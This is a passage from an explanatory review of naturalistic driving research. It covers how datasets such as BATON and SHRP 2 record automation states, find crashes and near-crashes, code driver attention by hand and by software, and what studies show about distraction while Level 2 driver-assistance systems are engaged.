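Researchers usually determine the automation's state from two on/off signals, called flags. One shows whether a system is steering, and the other whether adaptive cruise control is managing the speed. In BATON, Wang and colleagues treat the car as assisted if either flag is on, so this label doesn't distinguish between automated steering alone, adaptive cruise control alone, and both together.

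| Steering | Speed control | Hours in BATON's test portion | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 73.3 | 45.2% |
| Off | On | 11.0 | 6.8% |
| On | Off | 15.4 | 9.5% |
| On | On | 62.4 | 38.5% |

Drivers used only one of the two functions for 16.3 percent of the time. That is almost 30 percent of the time labeled "assisted", and it does not count as partial automation. Comparing assisted and manual driving by that label alone would mix people who were supervising both functions with people who were still working the pedals.

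The single label also hides changes in which only one function switches off. If a driver brakes and the speed control switches off while the steering stays on, the car still counts as "assisted" and the data show no takeover. Before filtering, BATON contains 2,224 changes from assisted to manual driving, and both flags went off together in only 244 of them. In the rest, one function was already off when the other ended. Some of these gaps may have lasted only a fraction of a second, but drivers often seem to take back control in two steps. Wang and colleagues publish the separate flags, so other researchers can define assisted driving differently.

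Flags can also switch on and off quickly, for example when a driver presses a button twice. In BATON, a new state counts only if it lasts at least one second. An assisted stretch must last at least two seconds and a manual one at least one second, and two events of the same type must be at least two seconds apart. These rules remove about a fifth of the changes, reducing handovers from 2,234 to 1,800 and takeovers from 2,224 to 1,793. Most of the removed changes may be false starts, but the rules would also remove a real takeover in which a driver took control for half a second to avoid a pothole.

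*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* applies similar filters to another dataset, ADAS-TO. Different filters can change the number of takeovers counted per hour even if drivers behave identically. The flag also only approximates when the driver acts, because a driver can start to brake or steer before the system switches off.

### What the messages leave out

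A flag shows that a system was on, but not what it detected or planned to do. Wang and Zhou, who built ADAS-TO, reviewed 323 takeovers in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of them (30 percent), the video showed that vehicle, but the logged data omitted it, included it late or conflicted with the video. The recordings did not include the factory system's choice of which vehicle to follow, so researchers cannot tell whether the system missed the vehicle, detected it and reacted badly, or detected it correctly while only the log was wrong. The cases were chosen for being dangerous, so the 30 percent is not the error rate of ordinary driving.

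Some cars broadcast part of what they detect. The OpenLKA team decoded the lane-line status of a Hyundai Ioniq 5, and obtained lane-detection signals from Volkswagen, Toyota, Honda and Tesla cars but not from Ford or Kia. To compare cars, the team simultaneously ran openpilot's lane detector on its own camera. This estimates lane position the same way in every car, but does not show what the factory system detected.

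A signal may be missing because it never reaches the bus that the recorder is connected to, or because nobody has decoded it. A car can have several CAN buses, each with its own DBC file. Fridman and colleagues proposed replacing RIDER's computer with one that could also record a second bus. OpenLKA lacks adaptive cruise control status for Kia cars, so researchers could not use its decoded signals to distinguish steering-only driving from driving with both functions in those cars.

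Signals with the same name may also measure different things. In CANTraj, which covers 266 vehicle types from 27 brands, the brake reading is a pedal position in some cars and a pressure or a torque in others. Only 48 of the 302 drives in the main test set have a continuous accelerator reading. Wang and Zhou left the accelerator out when they timed drivers' first actions, because pressing it switches the assistance off in some cars and only overrides it temporarily in others. Researchers who pool data from many brands could easily mistake such differences for differences between drivers.

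A software update could create the same problem within a single car by moving a signal or changing what a flag means. The old decoding file would still produce numbers, even if they were wrong. Researchers can catch a changed speed signal by comparing it with GPS speed on every trip, but they can't use GPS to check a lane-keeping flag.

Newer cars may also restrict access to the bus. A gateway, which controls which messages pass between the internal buses and the diagnostic port, can leave a recorder at that port with almost nothing to record. Authentication adds a code that proves a message came from a legitimate sender. It can stop a device like the comma 3X from steering the car, but researchers can still read the data unless the carmaker also encrypts them.

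Of the 107 papers with defences that Serag and colleagues reviewed, 88 mainly aimed to protect messages from tampering and 19 to keep them secret. These figures do not show how many cars on the road have either kind of protection. Serag and colleagues also concluded that switching to newer networks, such as CAN FD, an extension of CAN with longer messages, would not by itself solve the security problems. Switching to CAN FD would affect recording, however, because a recorder built only for the original format cannot read its messages.

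### Filming the dashboard, and only listening

Where the bus does not supply the automation's state, researchers can turn to video of the dashboard. Fridman and colleagues use image-recognition software to read the car's state from the recordings of an instrument-cluster camera. These recordings show what the car displayed to the driver, which may matter more than the internal flag for judging whether the driver knew the system was off. They can also help researchers decode the bus data, by letting them look for a bit that changes whenever a symbol appears. But the software has to handle a different display in each model, and the camera cannot record anything the carmaker chose not to show.

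A recorder could fill some of the other gaps by sending queries to the car, but RIDER can only listen. A recorder that transmits can interfere with the car even without sending a command. Every unit normally signals an error when it receives a malformed message, which interrupts the sender. A recorder set to the wrong speed could misread every message as malformed and keep interrupting the senders. Each failed attempt adds 8 to the sender's error count, so a working unit could pass the limit of 255 and stop communicating after 32 failures in a row.

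Listen-only mode removes this risk because RIDER then sends no error signals. OpenLKA took a similar precaution by running its comma 3X as a passive dashcam, and checked that the factory system still worked normally. But in listen-only mode, MIT's RIDER also cannot send the diagnostic queries that make decoding easier, so anyone who wants diagnostic readings has to collect them with other equipment.

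## How do thousands of hours of recording become events that can be compared?

In most recorded driving, nothing goes wrong. To learn what raises the risk of a crash, researchers have to find the few seconds that matter, cut them out as epochs, and describe each one in the same terms. They also need epochs of ordinary driving for comparison. For SHRP 2, the Virginia Tech team did this with simple algorithms and more than 100 people who watched video. Researchers have since tried to automate more of the video review.

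### Searching for crashes

Hankey and colleagues ran a dozen algorithms, called triggers, on the 5,512,900 trip files of drivers who had consented. Each trigger searches for a pattern, such as very hard braking, that often accompanies a crash or a narrow escape. The triggers only mark moments to check, and a person then watches the video to decide what happened.

The table shows five of the triggers. Accelerations are in g, where 1 g is 9.8 metres per second squared. A flag counts as valid if the video showed a crash, a near-crash or a milder conflict.

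| Trigger | Pattern | Crashes | Near-crashes | Valid flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Slowing at 0.65 g or more | 626 | 3,950 | 22% |
| Motorway braking | Slowing at 0.3 g or more on a motorway | 28 | 1,500 | 8% |
| Anti-lock brakes | The anti-lock system switches on | 456 | 1,462 | 4% |
| Sideways force | 0.75 g or more to either side for 0.2 seconds | 218 | 71 | 2% |
| Evasive steering | Sideways acceleration changing by more than 1 g per second for 0.8 seconds | 384 | 56 | 1% |

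Braking at 0.65 g would stop a car from 50 km/h in about 15 metres, and people rarely brake that hard without a reason. The steering trigger was far less selective. It caught 384 crashes, but about 99 of every 100 flags were false alarms. The team accepted these false alarms because stricter thresholds would have missed more crashes. One event can set off several triggers, so it may appear in more than one row.

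Staff checked the most violent flagged moments first. They eventually watched parts of about 370,000 trips, or roughly 6.7 percent of the trip files, and identified 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes. That is about one event for every 1,300 trips recorded.

Triggers miss some events. If another car almost hits the side of a participant's car and the participant never brakes or swerves, the sensors may record nothing unusual. The team also used drivers' own reports, the recorder's automatic crash alerts, and a button that participants could press after an incident. About 15 percent of the button presses led to a valid event, though some of those events involved only other people's cars.

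The crash count includes many events that most people would not call crashes. Any contact with an object counts, and so does a single tyre leaving the road unintentionally. Of the 1,541 crashes on the project's public website, 637 were low-risk tyre strikes, such as clipping a kerb in a tight turn. Only 271 were serious enough that a driver would probably have had to report them to the police.

### When a close call counts as a near-crash

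A near-crash is an event in which the participant or another road user has to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre to avoid a crash. Deliberately cutting across two lanes is not a near-crash unless something unexpected follows, such as a car appearing from the blind spot. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (McClafferty and Walker, 2024) gives a rough guide for "rapid" of two seconds or less between the start of the reaction and the potential impact. Coders can depart from it when the video gives them reason to.

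The most common measure of urgency is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. It assumes that both vehicles keep their current speed and path.

Suppose a car travelling at 25 metres per second is 30 metres behind a van travelling at 20 metres per second. The gap closes at 5 metres per second, so the time to collision is 30 / 5 = 6 seconds. If the van slows to 5 metres per second while the gap is still 30 metres, the closing speed rises to 20 metres per second and the time to collision falls to 1.5 seconds.

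If the van then holds its speed, the braking needed to avoid a crash is the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. At first this is 25 / 60, or about 0.4 metres per second squared, which the driver could achieve by easing off the accelerator. After the van slows, it is 400 / 60, or about 6.7 metres per second squared (0.68 g), just above the threshold of the hard-braking trigger.

Time to collision misses some dangers. A car following five metres behind another at the same speed has no time to collision, because the gap is not closing. The measure also does not account for how bad the crash would be, so a conflict between a pedestrian and a truck can have the same value as one between a pedestrian and a bicycle. McClafferty and Walker therefore developed a four-level severity scale that combines time to collision, relative speed and the type of conflict with the coder's judgement.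 Coders agreed more often once they had training and reference sheets.

### Why later papers report more events

The number of SHRP 2 events depends on when researchers downloaded the data. In January 2015, TRB's *Release of Enhanced SHRP 2 Naturalistic Driving Study Safety Data Website* announced over 3,000 crashes and near-crashes combined. *Crashing Left vs. Right*, a study of the direction of collisions, uses 1,465 crashes and 2,272 near-crashes. The 2016 release had slightly more of both. By 2019, Dingus and colleagues reported more than 1,900 crashes and 6,900 near-crashes, and *Harnessing Ambient Sensing & Naturalistic Driving Systems* (2020) gives 1,877 and 6,881.

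The driving had ended in 2013, so the increase came from finding and coding more events in the same recordings. Hankey and colleagues had expected this because they had concentrated on crashes and checked the most violent flags first, which left many near-crashes and some mild crashes undiscovered. They also reported 3,950 confirmed near-crashes from the hard-braking trigger alone, while the released set contained 2,705 in total. Staff had probably confirmed many near-crashes that they had not yet coded, although the same near-crash may sometimes have set off the trigger twice.

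The additions also lowered the share of events that were crashes, from 36 percent in 2016 to about 21 percent later. A researcher who pools crashes and near-crashes could therefore get a different risk estimate from the newer release, even with the same method. Hankey and colleagues asked researchers to state which version they used and what they left out.

### Sampling ordinary driving

A habit that often precedes crashes, such as checking the mirrors, may be just as common when nothing goes wrong. *A Review of Data Analytic Applications in Road Traffic Safety. Part 1* compares this to epidemiology, where researchers have to study the habits of healthy people as well as sick people.

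The comparison group in a naturalistic study consists of baselines, which are periods of ordinary driving. Hankey and colleagues drew 20,000 at random, in proportion to each participant's driving time. Someone who accounted for 0.1 percent of all driving time would contribute about 20 baselines, and everyone contributed at least one. Only time above 5 mph counted, so that long waits at traffic lights would not fill the sample.

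The team had to start coding before all the driving data had come in, so it drew baselines for each driver once that person's files were complete and rebalanced the sample at the end. This left 12,586 extra baselines. Researchers can add them for statistical power, but the combined sample then over-represents some drivers relative to how much they drove.

This is a case-cohort design, in which researchers compare the events with a random sample of driving by all participants. Hankey and colleagues also considered a case-crossover design, which pairs each event with several stretches of driving that match it on features such as time of day, weather and type of road. Matching removes some misleading differences, but it makes the sample unrepresentative, so researchers cannot use it to estimate how often people use a phone at the wheel. They would also have to agree on which features to match,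 and each research question might need its own sample. Hankey and colleagues chose the case-cohort design because one sample could serve many questions.

*ScVLM* (2024), a project to identify SHRP 2 events with AI, pairs each five-second clip of a crash, tyre strike or near-crash with a random clip from earlier in the same trip. The driver and car are therefore the same, and the weather is probably similar, but the road may be quite different.

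For some questions, researchers can search the whole recording instead of sampling it. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (Ali, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) used the car's rotation, its GPS heading and a digital map to find more than 2.1 million turns at junctions. This gives a direct count of exposure, but it works only for things that the sensors or map can identify, which rules out behaviour such as eating.

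### Reading an odds ratio

With events and baselines coded in the same way, researchers can calculate an odds ratio. The numbers below are invented.

| | Handling a phone | Not handling a phone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes and near-crashes | 150 | 950 | 1,100 |
| Baselines | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The odds of phone use are 150 to 950 among the events and 500 to 9,500 among the baselines. The odds ratio is

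$$\frac{150/950}{500/9500} = \frac{150 \times 9500}{950 \times 500} = 3.$$

Because the baselines are a random sample of driving time, they can be used to estimate how much of that time drivers spent handling a phone. If the baselines represent 100,000 hours of driving, drivers handled a phone for 5 percent of that time, or 5,000 hours, and had 150 events while doing so, which is 30 per 1,000 hours. In the other 95,000 hours they had 950 events, or 10 per 1,000 hours. Events were therefore three times as frequent per hour when drivers were handling a phone.

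The ratio does not give anyone's chance of crashing, which could be tiny in both conditions, or show that phones caused the difference. The people who use phones most may also be young and drive late at night, or drivers may pick up their phones in slow, dense traffic, where near-crashes are common anyway. Some of the events would then have happened without the phone. Drivers may also avoid using a phone when the road looks dangerous, which would make the ratio too low. Statistical models can adjust for age, traffic and other coded factors, but not for factors nobody recorded.

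The estimated risk of phone use also depends on the comparison group. The 9,500 baselines without a phone may include drivers who were eating or reaching for a bag. If those activities are also risky, phone use will look less dangerous than it would compared with attentive driving.

The definition of an event can also change the result. *Multitasking additional-to-driving* (2020) lists several definitions, including all crashes, all crashes except low-risk tyre strikes, and only rear-end crashes in which the participant hit the car ahead. Distraction may make a driver much more likely to hit the car ahead but have little to do with clipping a kerb. Pooling the two kinds of crash would then weaken the measured link between distraction and crashes.

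Small samples make any ratio uncertain. With the invented counts, the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 3.6. With a tenth as many events in the same proportions, it runs from 1.7 to 5.2. Even these intervals are too narrow if a few drivers account for many of the events. Studies of automation often have few events to analyze. NHTSA (2026) lists only 157 crashes and near-crashes from a Virginia Tech study of cars with Level 2 systems between 2019 and 2023. Including near-crashes helps increase the sample, though researchers still debate how well they stand in for crashes. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) supports using moderate and severe near-crashes.

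### Coding eyes, hands and drowsiness by hand

Hankey and colleagues' coders filled in 75 variables for each crash and near-crash, and 37 of those variables for each baseline. They recorded whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, any signs of impairment, and up to three secondary tasks with start and end times.

For an event, the coder first identifies what started the conflict, such as the car ahead braking, and then codes distraction from five seconds before that moment until the conflict ends. For a baseline, the reference point is one second before the end, which makes the window about six seconds long. If a conflict lasts four seconds, the coder has about nine seconds in which to notice a phone, so events may show slightly more secondary tasks because their windows are longer. Researchers can correct for this by using the recorded task times to cut every window to the same length.

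A six-second window also shows little about how drivers start and finish a task. *The impact of road traffic context on secondary task engagement while driving* therefore uses the NEST dataset, in which coders followed secondary tasks for longer periods around distraction-related SHRP 2 events.

The 75 variables do not include a continuous record of where the driver looked, so coders make one separately. They step through the video of the driver's face and assign each frame to a region such as the road ahead, a mirror, the instrument panel or a phone. Consecutive frames in the same region make up a glance. At 15 frames a second, a driver who looks away for 30 frames has had their eyes off the road for two seconds. Those two seconds could be one long glance or four glances of about half a second, so researchers usually need the longest glance as well as the total.

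According to the review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), naturalistic datasets normally provide only coarse gaze regions instead of eye tracking. These codes can show that a driver was facing the road, but not whether the driver saw a cyclist on it.

A common measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS, the percentage of time the eyes are closed. Usually, a frame counts as closed if the eyelids cover at least 80 percent of the pupil, and researchers calculate the share of closed frames over a minute or longer. For example, 216 closed frames out of the 1,800 in a minute of video at 30 frames a second give 12 percent. In a six-second epoch at 15 frames a second, three ordinary blinks of three frames each would already give 10 percent, so the measure needs longer recordings. The video must also be sharp enough to show the eyelids.

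SHRP 2 coders judged drowsiness from the driver's appearance and used a single category for drivers who looked drowsy, fatigued or asleep. *Exploring Monitoring Systems Data for Driver Distraction and Drowsiness Research* uses the output of driver-monitoring systems instead. This avoids hand coding, but the results depend on how well those systems recognise a tired driver.

### Checking the coders

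Most SHRP 2 coders worked part time, and many of them were students. New coders could work at most four hours a day, with a ten-minute break after each hour. They studied about 40 coded examples and had to score 90 percent on a test before coding on their own. A second person checked every crash and near-crash, and at least a quarter of each coder's baselines.

About every two months, the coders took a test scored against answers their supervisors had agreed on. They matched 88 percent of the answers for crashes and near-crashes and 92 percent for baselines. When they coded the same recordings again months later, they matched their earlier coding 91 percent of the time for events and 97 percent for baselines. Traffic density was the hardest variable, with only 63 percent agreement for events, but this rose to 92 percent when answers one step apart on the scale counted as matches.

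Choosing what started the conflict was a bigger problem. Coders repeated their own earlier choice less than 80 percent of the time, and the timing of many other variables depends on that choice. If a coder picks the van's lane change once and its braking two seconds later another time, a quick look at a phone may fall inside one window and outside the other.

These percentages also do not allow for agreement by chance. Suppose drivers hold a phone in 5 percent of clips. A coder who never marks a phone will match the correct answer 95 percent of the time and be useless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

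$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Here both equal 0.95, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1. Overall scores across 75 variables can look high in the same way, because many variables, such as whether the car rolled over, almost always have the same answer.

### Giving the work to software

Hand coding is practical for a few seconds around an event, but not for the long stretches of assisted driving that MIT's researchers want to study. At 100 dollars a minute, a lower rate than Smith and colleagues estimate, coding MIT's 20,000 hours of face video would cost about 120 million dollars.

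One early use of computer vision on SHRP 2 was to search the road video for construction zones, which coders had marked only in events and baselines. Abodo, Rittmuller and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Work Zones in SHRP 2 NDS Videos*, built software to find them throughout the collection of about two petabytes.

For the face video, Fridman and colleagues use neural networks, programs that learn to recognise patterns from labelled examples. People label a sample of frames by the region the driver is looking at, and the network learns from these to give a region and a confidence score for each new frame. Researchers need to test the network on drivers who were not in the training sample, because some drivers turn their whole head towards the centre console and others move only their eyes. A network that has learned one person's habits may fail on someone else.

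In semi-automatic labelling, software labels the easy frames and people check the uncertain ones. The corrected labels can then go back into the training sample. This saves a lot of work, but it misses frames that the software labels wrongly with high confidence, perhaps because sunglasses hide the eyes, so people also need to check a random sample of the confident labels. Fridman and colleagues keep manual coding and expert review in their process, but their paper on the study's design gives no accuracy figures for the glance labels.

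Software that labels most frames correctly can still greatly overestimate how often a rare behavior occurs. Suppose drivers look at a phone in 200 of 10,000 frames, and the software catches 90 percent of those frames but wrongly marks 2 percent of the rest. It will find 180 real cases and add 196 false ones. About 98 percent of its labels are correct, but it marks 376 frames as phone use, almost twice the true number. Errors also distort the length of glances, because a single wrong frame in the middle of a three-second glance splits it into two shorter ones.

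Software errors are a bigger problem if their rate changes with the condition being studied. Drivers may sit further back when the automation is on, and the software may mistake a lowered chin for a look at a phone. It would then report a rise in distraction that never happened. Researchers can check for this by hand-coding random frames from manual and assisted driving and measuring the error rate separately for each.

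Some labels don't need video. In BATON, Wang and colleagues use fixed rules to label actions such as braking and turning from the car's signals. An expert who checked 500 five-second windows without seeing the labels agreed with the rules in 96 percent of them, a kappa of 0.953. This is strong agreement, but a check by one expert doesn't measure how much experts differ. In 31 percent of windows the driver was doing more than one of the listed actions, such as braking while turning, and the main label keeps only one.

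Video alone was much less reliable for the same job. A program given only the front-camera video had a macro-F1 score of 0.592, where chance would give about 0.14 and a perfect score is 1. Macro-F1 is an average across the seven actions that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in words. They appeal to researchers because a coder could ask a new question, such as whether the driver is holding a cup, without training a separate program for it. *Vision-Language Models can Identify Distracted Driver Behavior from Naturalistic Videos* (2023) was an early attempt to recognise common distractions with few labelled examples.

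General models still have trouble with the details that matter in a car. Lerch, Mulugurthi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language Models for Driver Monitoring Systems*, tested three of them on descriptions of fine-grained driver activities and found that none was reliably accurate. Training a model on detailed descriptions improved its performance, including on a second set of driver videos. A language model did the scoring, so the results depend partly on how well it scored. The main videos came from a controlled setting, and results may be worse with the poor light and awkward camera angles of an ordinary car. Newer models may also do better than the three tested.

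Describing a driver's attention is harder than naming an activity, because a fluent description of the road may not match what the driver looked at. *Interpretable Modeling of Driver Attention Shifts with a Vision-Language Model* (2025) explores whether a few expert-corrected examples can bring a model's descriptions closer to a specialist's. A close match would show that the model had learned to interpret a scene as the specialist does, but confirming where the driver had looked would require eye tracking.

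*How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) compares models' and people's answers to the same multiple-choice questions about the same image sequences. The human answers initially came from three people with technical backgrounds. That is a small group to set a standard, given that SHRP 2's trained coders often disagreed about something as simple as traffic density.

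## Do drivers pay less attention when the automation is on?

Several naturalistic studies have found that drivers look away from the road more, or use their hands more for things other than driving, when a Level 2 system is steering and controlling the speed. The largest early study did not find this. The studies differed in who owned the cars, how long people drove them and what the systems could do, so comparing them gives some clues about when drivers pay less attention.

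The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites decades of research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and tend to become complacent. Drivers may also change their habits in response to a new feature, which researchers call behavioural adaptation. But automation could also help, because drivers who no longer make constant small steering corrections have more time to watch the traffic.

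Researchers infer attention from secondary tasks, hands on the wheel and where the driver is looking, because recordings do not show it directly. These measures do not always agree.

### 120 people in loaned cars

The first NHTSA-sponsored study of everyday driving with these systems ran from September 2016 to December 2017. Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018) at Virginia Tech leased ten cars, two each of the Audi Q7, Infiniti Q50, Mercedes E350, Tesla Model S and Volvo XC90, and lent them to 120 people around Washington, DC, for four weeks each. Each car had the same type of recorder as the SHRP 2 cars and a camera pointed at the instrument cluster, so software could tell from the display whether the automation was on.

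The participants were aged 25 to 54 and had to drive at least 60 miles on a normal weekday. The team paid more to people who drove over 1,200 miles during the loan, but nothing extra for using the automation. In total, the participants drove 216,585 miles, including 70,384 with automated steering and speed control both on.

Coders then examined 3,430 periods of 15 seconds when drivers could have used both functions, generally above 40 mph on roads with visible lane markings.

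| | Both functions on | One on | Neither on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 1,295 | 1,083 | 1,052 |
| Epochs with any secondary task | 59.9% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Time with eyes off the road during those epochs | 13.2% | 11.2% | 11.7% |

Drivers did slightly fewer secondary tasks when both functions were on, but the difference was not statistically significant. Russell and colleagues adjusted for the road, traffic, weather, car model and the driver's age and gender, and got a p-value of 0.0506, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. If automation made no difference, chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about one time in twenty. The result does not rule out a link between automation and secondary tasks. The pattern did not change significantly over the four weeks.

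But counting secondary tasks is a crude way to measure inattention. The most common task was interacting with a passenger, which people can do while watching the road. The list also included adjusting or monitoring the instrument panel, although a driver who checks there whether the system can still see the lane markings is supervising it properly. The count also depends on the length of the epoch. Drivers did a secondary task in 62 percent of the 15-second epochs, but in 53 percent, about the same as in SHRP 2, when the team looked at only six seconds.

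During epochs with a secondary task, however, drivers looked away from the road for slightly more of the time when both functions were on. This difference was not statistically significant either, but the same combination of fewer secondary tasks and more time looking away appeared in a smaller experiment, in which 48 people each drove a Tesla Model S alone for about four hours on a set route. They did a secondary task in 64.7 percent of epochs with both functions on and 72.7 percent with neither. During those epochs, their eyes were off the road for 20.8 percent of the time with both functions on and 15.6 percent with neither. Automation may therefore have led people to do secondary tasks less often but look at them for longer, though neither sample is strong enough to establish this.

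Drivers also used the systems in ways the manufacturers did not intend in 247 (19 percent) of the 1,295 epochs with both functions on. In 140 of these they were on an unsuitable type of road, in 81 it was raining, and in 45 they had both hands off the wheel. Nineteen epochs involved two of these problems. Coders did not see anyone attach an object to the wheel to fool the system. The university required participants to have good driving records, so less careful drivers might have behaved worse.

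### How drivers answered requests to intervene

A request to intervene is an alert that the driver needs to act. In these cars, all such requests came from the steering system. Four of the five models issued one when they did not detect the driver's hands on the wheel, and the Infiniti issued one when it crossed a lane marking.

Coders examined 449 requests. In 331 of them (74 percent), the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel, so most of the requests were unnecessary, at least as reminders to hold it. Participants complained that the requests were confusing or annoying. Drivers may also learn to respond without thinking to an alert that is usually wrong.

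In the other 118 cases, the driver's hands were off the wheel. In 95 of these, the driver visibly reacted within five seconds by glancing at the instrument panel, reaching for the wheel or braking. These reactions took an average of 0.94 seconds. Drivers put a hand back on the wheel within five seconds in 83 cases, after an average of 1.79 seconds.

These averages leave out drivers who did not respond in time. In 35 of the 118 cases, or 30 percent, the driver did not put a hand back on the wheel within five seconds, and in 23 of those the driver showed no reaction at all. Russell and colleagues suggest that some drivers were testing the system. They describe six cases, all from a driver's first week, in which the driver was looking ahead in clear weather with their hands hovering near the wheel or resting in their lap, often while explaining the system to a passenger. Testing is a reasonable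 explanation for those six cases, but they do not describe the other 29 in detail.

Three of the car models displayed a silent visual prompt before the full alert. Drivers did not respond to 108 of 129 such prompts, possibly because a driver watching the road can easily miss an icon on the instrument panel.

None of the requests came during a crash or near-crash, so the response times describe routine reminders. They show that most drivers were willing to touch the wheel when asked, but not how quickly they would have understood a real hazard.

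### Thirty owners over a year

A later Virginia Tech analysis, *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (2019), found a clear increase in distraction among people driving their own cars. It was published by the AAA Foundation, a US road-safety research charity, and used recordings of 30 people around Washington whose cars had both adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance. Each person contributed about a year of data between November 2016 and June 2018.

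When these owners used both systems together, their odds of doing any secondary task were 50 percent higher than when they drove without them, and their odds of doing a visual or manual task, such as handling a phone, were 80 percent higher. They also looked at things unrelated to driving more often and for longer.

When the odds of a task rise by 80 percent, its frequency rises by less than 80 percent. If drivers do a visual or manual task in 30 percent of epochs without automation, the odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Raising those odds by 80 percent gives 0.77, which corresponds to 44 percent of epochs. That is still a large increase, with drivers doing the task in about one more of every seven epochs.

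However, coders saw the owners speeding less often with both systems on, in 11 percent of epochs compared with 17.5 percent under similar conditions without them. One plausible reason is that adaptive cruise control holds the set speed, while a person using the pedals may gradually speed up.

In the same report, 120 people driving loaned cars showed the opposite pattern. They were more likely to do a secondary task and to look away from the road when driving manually. But with both systems on, they sped slightly more often (19 percent of epochs against 16 percent) and looked drowsy more often (5.4 percent against 3.4 percent).

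The report's data come from the study by Russell and colleagues, under its earlier name, the Mixed Function Automation study, so they are not separate evidence that distraction does not rise. *Mixed-Function Automation in Naturalistic Settings*, by Blanco, Russell and colleagues, described the study when 47 of the planned 120 drivers had finished. The sponsor, region, five car models and four-week loans all match those in Russell and colleagues' study.

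Two analyses of the same loaned-car recordings do not fully agree. In 2018 the difference in secondary tasks fell just short of statistical significance, while in 2019 the team reported more secondary tasks in manual driving. The analyses also led to different conclusions about crash and near-crash rates. The choice of epochs and measures can evidently change the result even when the drivers and the video are the same.

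### The Volvo trials

Researchers from MIT's AgeLab and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, found that distraction rose within a month, even in borrowed cars. In their Massachusetts trial, ten people each drove a Volvo S90 for a month. The car had Pilot Assist, which combines adaptive cruise control with steering that keeps the car in the middle of its lane.

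IIHS revised its published results after finding mistakes in how its staff had coded the video. According to the correction in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), the researchers recoded all the Volvo footage and left out ten drivers of another model, whose videos had not gone through the same checks. In the corrected results, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

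A 17-fold rise can come from a behaviour that was very rare to begin with. If drivers had both hands off the wheel in 0.5 percent of the early clips, for instance, the later figure would be 8.5 percent. With only ten drivers, one or two people could also account for much of the change, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, applied the same method to 29 people who borrowed an S90 for four weeks. The loans took place over three years, during which Volvo updated the software twice, so the researchers divided the drivers by version:

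- **Group A (10 drivers)** drove before either update.
- **Group B (10 drivers)** drove after Volvo had improved the lane-centring.
- **Group C (9 drivers)** drove after Volvo had also changed the attention reminders.

All three groups did more visual and manual tasks, such as eating or using electronics, with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. Groups A and B became more distracted with Pilot Assist in the second half of the month. Group C was highly distracted from the start, and did something else for more than 30 percent of the time it used the system (IIHS, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, 2024).

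Group C had the newest reminders, but by then the team had also started to recruit only people who did a lot of highway driving, where Pilot Assist works best. Because both things changed between groups B and C, the study can't show whether the reminders made drivers worse. Reagan said the team could not be sure the differences came from the software.

### Does novelty explain the disagreement?

The AAA Foundation suggests that drivers start in a "novelty" phase, when they explore the system and keep an eye on it, and later come to rely on it and become more willing to look away. On this account, the people with loaned cars were still learning the system after four weeks, while the owners had come to rely on it. The Foundation also mentions training as a possible cause, because the borrowers received detailed instruction and the owners had no formal orientation from the researchers.

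The Volvo trials help to test both ideas, along with ownership and the kind of driving people did.

| | Virginia Tech borrowers | Virginia Tech owners | Volvo groups A and B | Volvo group C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 120 | 30 | 20 | 9 |
| Whose car | Loaned for 4 weeks | Their own, for about a year | Loaned for 4 weeks | Loaned for 4 weeks |
| Training | Included a test drive | No formal training | Probably included a test drive | Probably included a test drive |
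| Recruited for heavy driving | Yes | No, for owning the systems | No | Yes, on highways |
| More distracted with automation on | No | Yes | Yes, and increasingly | Yes, from the start |

Groups A and B fit the idea of a novelty phase well. But if that phase can end within a few weeks, the 120 Virginia Tech borrowers should also have shown some sign of change, and they did not. Group C seems to have skipped the phase. Time with a system probably matters for many drivers, but there is no fixed period after which they start to rely on it. None of these studies followed the same people from their first day with a system through a full year, so the evidence for these phases comes from comparing different groups.

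The borrowers' own ratings suggest that they trusted the automation, though AAA Foundation also raises the possibility that they did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their trust in both the steering and the speed control at about 5.6 after the first training session. By the end, trust in the speed control had risen to 5.9 and trust in the steering had barely changed, at 5.7.

Training alone is also an unlikely explanation. The Virginia Tech team's home visit took about an hour and a half and included a test drive and a reminder to keep hands on the wheel at all times. The Volvo drivers probably had similar instruction, because MIT's month-long loans of the same model began with training of about the same length. They became distracted anyway, and since the Volvos were all on loan, drivers don't need to own the car for this to happen.

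Reagan and colleagues suspect that group C was distracted so early partly because its drivers often used the automation on suitable roads. But the Virginia Tech borrowers also drove long distances and did not show the same increase in distraction, so heavy driving does not distinguish the groups either.

Differences between the systems may also have mattered. In some of Virginia Tech's cars, the steering system only nudged the car back when it neared a lane marking, and most of the systems could not keep the car centred, though many participants had expected them to. Russell and colleagues judged that all of them needed frequent intervention. A driver who has to correct the car every few moments has less chance to read a message than one whose car steers more smoothly. This could explain much of the disagreement, but Russell and colleagues combined the results for all five models, so their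 published figures can't be used to test it.

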